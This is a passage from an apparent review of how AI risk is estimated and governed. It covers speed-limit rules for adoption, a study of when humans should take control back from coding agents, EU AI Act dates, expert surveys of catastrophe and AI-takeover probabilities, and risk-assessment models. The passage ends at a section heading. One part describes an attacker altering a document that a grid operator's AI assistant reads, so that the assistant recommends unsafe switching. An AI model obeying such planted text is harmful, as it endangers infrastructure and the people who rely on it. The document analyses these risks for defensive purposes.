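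One solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator calculates how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows at the time, and sets that level as the firm's maximum. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit. A grid regulator might, for example, let AI control 10 percent of substations this year and 25 percent next year if no serious faults appear.

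Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case result. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path. A firm that knows more might learn of a fault and go slower than the limit. They assume that the firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so if the firm prefers to hold back, society should want that too.

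They also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only rule that both provides that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to change it later. A firm therefore can't gain by waiting for the regulator to give in.

The guarantee depends on the firm being at least as eager as society to adopt the technology. A hospital that fears lawsuits might adopt a life-saving system too slowly, and an upper limit on scale would not speed it up. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and stop firms that exceed the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They show how to include safety work by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time. Slower adoption then allows time to fix the technology as well as to learn about its harms.

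### When to hand work back to people

In the speed-limit model, adoption never reverses, but an operator who still has a fallback can take control back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision for one project that can pass between a human with AI assistance and an AI agent working alone. Its main assumption is that one incident makes others more likely. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then base its next steps on the result.

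The model uses a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the hazard rate of the next and the effect fades with time. Suppose one incident a week arises on its own and each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more. The long-run total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 incidents a week. If checking halves the average number triggered to 0.25, the total falls to about 1.33. In the simulations, checking reduces only triggered incidents, so some incidents occur even with the most careful supervisor.

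Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones. They fitted models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions with 52 incidents. A second test covered 9,017 decisions in simulated tasks. In both tests, models that used the incident history predicted better than similar models without it. This supports watching an agent more closely after an error, but is weaker evidence that one error causes the next, since a difficult task could produce several errors independently. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and the incident labels provisional.

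The rest of the study is a computer simulation in which a program learned when to switch control by weighing the quality of the work against risk, staff costs and the cost of each handover. The program achieved a better overall score than leaving either the human or the AI permanently in charge. When projects started under AI control, the human's share of the time in charge rose from 0.9 percent when incidents triggered others at half the baseline strength to 46.4 percent at the baseline and 73.6 percent at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 percent below the baseline to 25 percent above it cut the human's share from 76.0 to 13.7 percent.

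Higher handover costs made the party that started in control more likely to stay in control. An operator that lets manual control become expensive to restore may therefore keep using AI in conditions where it would once have switched back to manual control.

These percentages depend on invented costs and effects, so a power company can't use them as staffing targets. In the simulation, the supervisor sees every incident immediately and the human never loses the skill to take over. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection would let incidents accumulate before anyone responded. Their method also sets the rate of switching rather than its exact moment, so a critical system would need a separate emergency stop.

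### The European Union's dates

The European Union's AI Act is the large-scale rule closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's approach of treating sectors differently, and they cite its early draft as an example. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed the duties for these uses. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note from a legal directory, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

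| High-risk use | Duties apply from | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The lengths of the delays come from *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law. Both dates still stood in late November 2026. The amendment's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

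Unlike a speed limit, the Act lets hospitals and utilities use high-risk AI before these dates and meet its safety duties later, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply. The sandbox that Acemoglu and Lensman propose would instead make the most dangerous sectors wait to adopt AI. The postponed duties include record-keeping and human oversight, so the delay may also slow learning from use.

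Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after it, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and then avoid major changes. A grid operator could run an old system for years without meeting the rules that would apply to a newer, safer one.

The dates also don't depend on evidence of how safely the systems work. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had proposed starting the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but only new legislation can move them if serious incidents occur. The Commission's proposal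 would not have tied the dates to how safely the systems were working either.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's duties for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only delayed them. The models partly support her, because in them a delay is useful only if somebody learns or prepares during it. They don't show that the duties are too demanding, which depends on how much harm the duties would prevent.

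The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is currently high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from an outside assessor. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing AI Act duties that duplicate medical-device law. The committee's position has not changed the law.

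Britain is moving closer to a limit on medical AI that adapts as evidence accumulates. In September 2026, a national commission recommended that regulators authorise products in stages, allowing use in controlled settings while developers gather more evidence. Regulators would also keep monitoring products after approval, because their performance can change between hospitals and after software updates. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that all 44 of the commission's recommendations have been accepted.

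## Expert surveys and forecasts

The models of Gan and Bostrom require a probability of catastrophe, which so far has come from individuals or small groups. Surveys collect the same kind of judgement from more people. But each survey covers a different event and period, so a reader has to put the answers on a common scale before comparing them.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental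 harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

In September 2025, the experts rated each risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In October and November, they saw how the panel had answered, read other people's reasons and could change their ratings. Of these experts, 214 completed the three rounds.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. This threshold is far below human extinction. A power failure across several countries would qualify even if it killed few people.

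The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe by 2030, and its last column expresses each probability as a cumulative hazard, H.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction in H |
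|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 47% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 46% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 41% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | about 49% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

The experts therefore thought that affordable measures would remove about half of the hazard from these risks, but they did not say which measures. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly and acknowledged that the experts may have imagined different policies.

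Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These scores are too close for their order to mean much. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm and unemployment, but none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

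Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and it would be a mistake to add these figures together because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers is more a cause of other disasters than a disaster in itself. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But if the categories mostly describe the same few events, the combined chance could be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

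### What the panel thought about critical operations

The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave health care a high rating for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. The category that combined manufacturing with farming, mining and construction received lower ratings.

These results are of little use for judging how vulnerable power and water are. The study grouped utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, although a blackout endangers people much faster than a closed shop does. It also put telecommunications companies in the information category with film studios. The ratings depend partly on how much each sector already uses AI, so a sector that looks safe now could become vulnerable as it adopts more.

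Excessive reliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. This ranking may understate the risk of operators losing their fallback, because the experts were looking only five years ahead and staff may take longer than that to lose their skills or retire. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field, reliance came eighth.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and members of the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The causes forecasters named most often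 were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

If such an event happens, experts thought there was a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by 62 percent, the chance that it happens at all, gives about 15 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The corresponding hazard rate is roughly 4 percent a year and stays near that level until 2050. These experts therefore expect the risk of serious accidents to last for decades rather than peak briefly.

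### Estimates of the worst outcomes

In its survey, AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences for the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The general version of the question has no end date. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the newer answers until September 2026.

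Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes before AI that can plan and act strategically. The eleven participants' answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. The group also put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if, by 2070, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human workers. Quoting the 38 percent without that condition would overstate the group's estimate of the total risk.

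In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked about a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Source | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
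| Researcher survey, December 2024 | Same | None | 10% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI, with no other catastrophe first | 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | More than a tenth of humanity killed | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% |

Some outcomes would count in one row but not in another. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count for the researchers and Samotsvety but not for the Forecasting Research Institute. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people would probably count only for the institute, because humanity could recover.

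### The same probability over 75 years or five

Since H = −ln(1 − P), a 5 percent probability gives an H of 0.051 and a 25 percent probability gives 0.288. These totals don't show when the risk occurs, so the table compares the same hazard spread evenly over 75 years, roughly the time left until 2100, and concentrated in the next five years. The researchers' question has no end date, so the 75 years are an assumption in their case.

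| Total probability | H | Yearly risk over 75 years | Risk in the first five of those years | Yearly risk if all the hazard falls within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.38% | 1.9% | 5.6% |

Suppose engineers need ten years to build a safeguard that halves the remaining hazard. If the 25 percent risk is spread over 75 years, most of it is still ahead when the safeguard is ready, and the total risk falls to 15 percent. If all of the risk falls within the next five years, the safeguard comes too late and the total stays at 25 percent. If the dangerous five years begin in 2045, the safeguard covers all of them and the total falls to 13 percent. Two people who agree on the 25 percent could therefore disagree about whether the safeguard is worth building, because they expect the risk at different times.

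The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates are more useful here because they cover several dates. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Measured by H, about a tenth of the century's hazard comes by 2030, two fifths between 2030 and 2050, and half between 2050 and 2100. The hazard rate averages about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent afterwards. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent, by contrast, falls within 18 months.

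Under slow progress, the institute's experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Their estimates under rapid progress are about 12 times as high for 2030 but only five times as high for 2100. These are group medians, and the median respondent may differ from one date to the next, so the yearly rates are only approximate.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate was 15 percent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. These estimates roughly indicate the background risk from other causes, although forecasters disagreed about whether any future catastrophe would be free of AI's influence.

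### Why the panels give different answers

The two expert panels' forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 15 percent chance by 2031 of an event from any AI cause, for which 50 deaths would be enough. The second event should be much more likely, since its threshold for deaths is lower and its threshold for financial loss is the same.

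Part of the difference may come from the definitions. The Delphi scale included damage to democracy and privacy, which the other question left out. It also covered harm over five years, so some experts may have added up many small losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progress is slow, the institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If losses don't fall after that, the total will pass $100 billion before the end of 2029. An expert who counted this way might call ordinary fraud a catastrophe, though AI would cause only part of it.

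The way researchers combine the answers also affects the estimate. Suppose eight experts say 5 percent and two say 80 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 20 percent. Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest answers and takes the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 8 percent. The Delphi figures are means, while most of the others are medians. In the researcher survey of December 2024, the mean was 18.3 percent, nearly twice the median.

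Estimates also depend on who answers. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people completed the survey. They also let experts nominate themselves, and warn that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts rated risks in their own specialities, which could raise the estimates further. Samotsvety's estimate falls from 25 to 14 percent among only the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, before joining the group.

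AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent responded. Of the 1,489 whose answers to the extinction questions Portfolio reports, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. They number about 760, or 4 percent of those invited. The views of those who did not answer are unknown. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. In the 2023 round, her team found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely, but worried people could still have responded more often within each group.

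Small changes of wording can change answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of the future. Wording could also affect estimates of extinction risk, where people have even less experience to guide them.

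Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way and reports critics' concern that it distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Portfolio describes a different study, which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

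Opinions about the pace of AI are also hard to track over time. In December 2024, 34 percent of the researchers surveyed preferred slower global development over the next five years, and the same share preferred faster development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. Researchers may have become more cautious, but the two surveys used different questions.

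Some disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

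Superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, while specialists know more about how AI works. Neither advantage proves much about how well they can predict an unprecedented event. A survey can show how widely opinions vary, but close agreement would not make them accurate. The Delphi study's interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities describes only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so the actual risk could easily lie outside it.

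*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including earlier surveys and arguments about them.

### When experts underestimate progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The experts may be underestimating the danger too, but total risk depends both on how likely AI is to reach a given level and on how likely a catastrophe is if it does.

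Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of 20 percent and slow progress 80 percent. The institute puts the risk by 2100 at 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress, so the forecaster's total is 3.6 percent. If progress turns out to be rapid, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 10 percent, as long as the institute's figure was right. If the true risk under rapid progress is 3 percent, the original estimate was slightly too high, even though the forecaster thought rapid progress was unlikely. If the true risk is 30 percent, the original estimate was far too low.

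Test scores are mainly evidence about the first part. They show that AI can solve harder problems, but not whether people can keep control of it or whether a power company will let it open circuit breakers. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the institute's survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The experts' error is therefore a reason to raise estimates of risk, but it doesn't show by how much.

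The probabilities of the scenarios are uncertain too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced its expert panel, pointed out that an early question asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. The institute agreed to correct how it had reported the answers. Combining the catastrophe estimates requires the probability of each scenario. With slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be 6 percent if they were equally likely and 2.8 percent if rapid progress had a 10 percent chance.

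## Engineering models that add up failures across sectors

Engineers who assess nuclear plants break an accident into smaller failures, estimate how often each one happens, and calculate how often they would combine into a disaster. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, differs from surveys in which experts estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries later adopted it.

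### How the method works for a nuclear plant

An assessment starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts a reactor off from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel stays hot, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. An event tree maps what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safeguard works or fails. The diesel generators may start. If they don't, the staff may restore power in time. Each path ends in an outcome, from a safe shutdown to a damaged core.

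A fault tree gives the probability at a branch. It starts with a failure, such as "no generator starts", and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means every cause below it has to occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If causes A and B are independent, the probability is P(A) × P(B) at an AND gate and P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) at an OR gate. Finally, the analysts estimate how much radioactive material each outcome would release and how many people it would harm.

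In a hypothetical plant, storms cut the grid connection 0.03 times a year. Each of two generators fails to start 2 percent of the time, and the staff fail to restore power one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0004. The core is then damaged 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.1 times a year, or about once in 830,000 years.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each generator's failures come from bad fuel that stops both. The probability that both fail rises to about 0.0014, and the core is damaged about once in 245,000 years. The risk has more than tripled, although each generator is as reliable as before. Common-cause failures raise the risk so much because they disable the backup along with the system it protects.

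### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. Developers also change an AI system after an assessment, through further training and new versions, and the system may reach its goal in ways they did not anticipate. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

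In the paper's version of the method, assessors start with what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They assign likelihood and severity to broad bands, such as tenfold ranges, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad probability bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they make the total imprecise. Suppose assessors find five separate ways AI could cause a major blackout and give each a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The combined chance is then between 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year. A sixth cause in a higher band would stand out, so the operator would know what to fix first. But the bands are too wide to show whether a new system had cut a grid's blackout risk by a third.

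### One scenario with its inputs and result

The AI risk organisation SaferAI has tried to produce more precise numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The general method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies four quantities:

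yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, a gang of about ten with about $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

The starting values come from crime statistics and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. The gang must succeed at every step of an attack, such as getting into the network and moving through it, so small improvements at each step multiply. In a hypothetical attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80 to 85 percent raises the chance of overall success from 11 to 20 percent.

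Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change the inputs at several levels of capability, each defined by the hardest security test problem the AI could solve. For each input they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values at random from one expert's ranges, multiplied them to get the yearly damage, and repeated this many times with different experts.

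The experts expected more damage at each higher level of capability, but the simulated results varied widely. The average increase in damage was higher than at least three quarters of the results because a minority of very high ones pulled it up. When Murray and colleagues had a language model make the same estimates, the predicted increase was much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

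Multiplying uncertain numbers almost always produces a wide range. If each of the four quantities is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about a factor of four. If the same expert overestimates all four, the error can reach a factor of sixteen. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves correlations between an expert's errors in the result.

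Human experts estimated AI's effect in only this scenario, and a language model produced the estimates for the other eight. Seven of the nine risk models showed a higher risk with the AI of October 2025. The risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the language model's estimates assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also often narrower than those in the starting data, and left out the rare, very large losses that had raised the average. These two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

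The estimates also become outdated quickly. In an earlier study by the same group, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated how much AI would help criminals develop and deploy malware as it became able to solve harder security problems. The study estimated that the AI models available at the time raised the chance of success by 5 to 10 percent. The nine newer risk models came before Claude Mythos Preview, so their results for a hypothetical, more capable AI may now be more relevant.

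Two of the nine scenarios concern electricity companies. In the larger one, a state's hackers enter the network of a company with 7 to 9 million customers and copy the plans of more than 1,000 substations. They then open the breakers at about 30 substations in three regions at once, cutting power to about a million customers. By the language model's estimate, the AI of late 2025 could not give meaningful help with attacks this sophisticated, but an AI able to solve all the test problems probably could. The models measure damage in dollars, so they count a death in a hospital without power only as a financial cost.

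Adding the nine results would not give a total, as with the Delphi panel's overlapping categories. Each scenario is narrow, so the sum would miss many attacks. It could also count some attacks twice, because one model of criminals who steal and sell passwords includes the damage from ransomware attacks by the buyers.

### Ten sectors and one shared model

Even if no failure is counted twice, adding risks across sectors gives the expected number of failures, not the chance of at least one. Suppose ten sectors, such as power, water and hospitals, each have a 1 percent chance of a major failure in a year. Adding these gives 10 percent, or 0.1 expected failures a year. If the sectors fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent.

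Now suppose all ten sectors use the same AI model, which fails everywhere at once and accounts for a tenth of each sector's failures. The shared model has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, and each sector has a further chance of about 0.9 percent of failing for its own reasons.

| | Independent sectors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in each sector | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of sector failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
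| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.011% | 0.11% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 0.1% |

A regulator who looked at one sector at a time would see no change. The chance of a year without any failure rises slightly, because some failures now happen together instead of in different years. But the chance that three or more sectors fail is nearly ten times as high. The true difference is larger, because independent failures in the same year might be months apart, while the shared model stops all ten sectors at once.

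Harm grows faster than the number of failed sectors. A hospital can manage without mains water for a while if trucks can deliver some, but not if fuel, roads and telephones have failed too. Suppose a failure kills 100 people per sector when one or two sectors fail, and 50,000 people in total when three or more do. Expected deaths are then about 16 a year with independent sectors and 63 with the shared model. Adding up the sectors separately would give 10 in both cases.

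The result depends heavily on the share of failures that come from the common model. If that share is 1 percent instead of 10, the chance of three or more failures is 0.02 percent, which is still nearly double the chance with independent sectors. If the share is 50 percent, the chance is 0.5 percent.

If ten sectors are split evenly between two models instead of all using one, and each model fails 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that three or more sectors fail rises to about 0.21 percent, because either model can fail. But the chance that all ten fail drops to about one in a million. Splitting the sectors is therefore worthwhile if society can cope with losing five but not ten, provided the two models don't share a weakness.

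A fallback helps in both respects. If each sector can carry on without the shared model nine times out of ten, and the fallbacks fail independently, the chance of three or more failures falls from 0.11 to about 0.017 percent. Independence becomes doubtful if staff in every sector have stopped practising at the same time.

### Failures that spread in both directions

A failure in one sector can also bring down another. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes how this might happen on a power grid. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance, and an attacker alters a document that the assistant reads. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A dispatcher short of time accepts it, and the change strains neighbouring systems. Other tools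 reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair.

A simple fault tree could underestimate this risk by treating the dispatcher's check as an independent safeguard. If the dispatcher checks the assistant's advice against the same altered document, one fault causes both the assistant and the check to fail.

Physical failures often spread over hours, which gives people time to respond. Thapa and colleagues argue that failures passing through AI could spread as fast as automated systems act. Automatic protection systems could make a disturbance worse if they react to each other. But the evidence for such cascades is thin. Only 23 of the 226 sources in the review dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attack and defence. These counts reflect how much each topic has been studied, not how often cascades happen.

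AI also depends on the services it helps to run. Data centres need electricity, and many also need water for cooling. A utility that uses a remote model needs a telecommunications link to reach it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a projection that demand from data centres will roughly triple between 2023 and 2030, and that AI will account for about 70 percent of their capacity by then.

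Suppose a power grid and an AI service each have a 1 percent chance per year of failing from internal causes. If the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in a year would be 0.01 percent. But suppose a blackout stops the AI service half the time, because its backup power runs out, and an AI outage shuts down the grid one time in five. The chance of both failing then rises to about 0.7 percent, seventy times as high.

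An ordinary event tree runs in one direction, from the initiating event to the outcome. To include a loop like this, analysts have to follow the systems through time as the power fails, the batteries run down, the AI stops, and the grid becomes harder to restart.

### Equipment that nobody can stop to test

Even a well-designed model needs failure rates, which are hard to measure for infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues found that operators of critical infrastructure often work with older equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing power. This makes it harder to connect AI tools and to monitor what they do. The equipment also has to keep running, so engineers can't repeat tests as freely as they could in a laboratory. They can't black out a city to see how an AI agent would respond, and testing unusual conditions on a live plant may be unsafe.

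Operators can take equipment offline only during short maintenance periods. To be 95 percent confident that an AI system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, engineers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single failure. If maintenance periods allow 100 trials a year, this takes about 30 years. Simulators can run many more trials, but their results apply to the real plant only as far as the simulators match it.

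Vendors make the problem worse because they control many of the models. Contracts may stop an operator from examining a model closely, and some vendors don't reveal which underlying model their product uses. When a vendor updates the model, earlier trials may no longer apply. A regulator who wanted to work out the ten-sector example with real numbers would also need to know which sectors share a model. Inventories of AI components could provide that information, but Thapa and colleagues say the tools for making them are immature. They add that knowing where a component came from does not show that it behaves safely.

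The review recommends measuring the whole time from the start of a fault until somebody contains it, because detecting faults quickly is not enough. If a monitor raises an alarm within a second but a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve a response, the AI has ten minutes to do damage. Shutting down automatically would be faster, but false alarms would then cause outages.

Like Stix and colleagues, the review recommends giving AI few permissions, and it also recommends making AI's actions reversible. Limited permissions make risk assessment easier. If an AI has no means of controlling a breaker, engineers can rule out the AI opening it directly without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes.

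### What the models leave out

Probabilistic risk assessment covers only failures that somebody has thought of, and even those are hard to estimate if they have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the controls of a uranium processing plant. If this has never happened, the number of attackers in the starting data is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero, so the analyst has to invent a starting value. Wisakanto and colleagues sensibly suggest adding a generous margin for unknown risks, but no calculation shows how large it should be.

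Unlike storms, attackers also adapt and look for weak points. Suppose a water company has three ways into its network, with success rates of 10, 6 and 2 percent. If the company cuts the 10 percent rate to 1 percent, the average falls from 6 to 3 percent, but an attacker who always picks the easiest way in still succeeds 6 percent of the time. A model that treats attacks as random would overstate the benefit of the repair. Criminals also change their methods, as when the Cl0p ransomware group began stealing data without encrypting it. Defenders adapt too, and the nine models leave out new defences, which could make the estimates too high.

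Slow harms are difficult to include in an event tree because they have no initiating event from which the tree can start. Schön and colleagues describe environmental harms of this kind, such as when people gradually lose local knowledge or use more resources because of efficiency gains.

Engineers can include some of these harms if they measure the change. In the nuclear example, the staff failed to restore power in one case out of ten. If they lose practice over ten years and start to fail half the time, the plant's risk becomes five times as high, even though every machine works as well as before. Regular drills would reveal this decline, and analysts could update the model. The gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be much harder to include, because no single failure marks the point at which people have lost it.

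## Controlled trials in clinics, laboratories and simulated networks

Engineering models need numbers that past records often can't supply, such as how many errors an AI assistant prevents or how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers can measure some of these by experiment. In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A difference in results that is too large to be luck is then probably due to the AI. Trials in clinics have measured harm that AI prevents, while a trial in a biology laboratory and tests on simulated computer networks have examined harm that AI could cause.

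### Breast screening in Sweden

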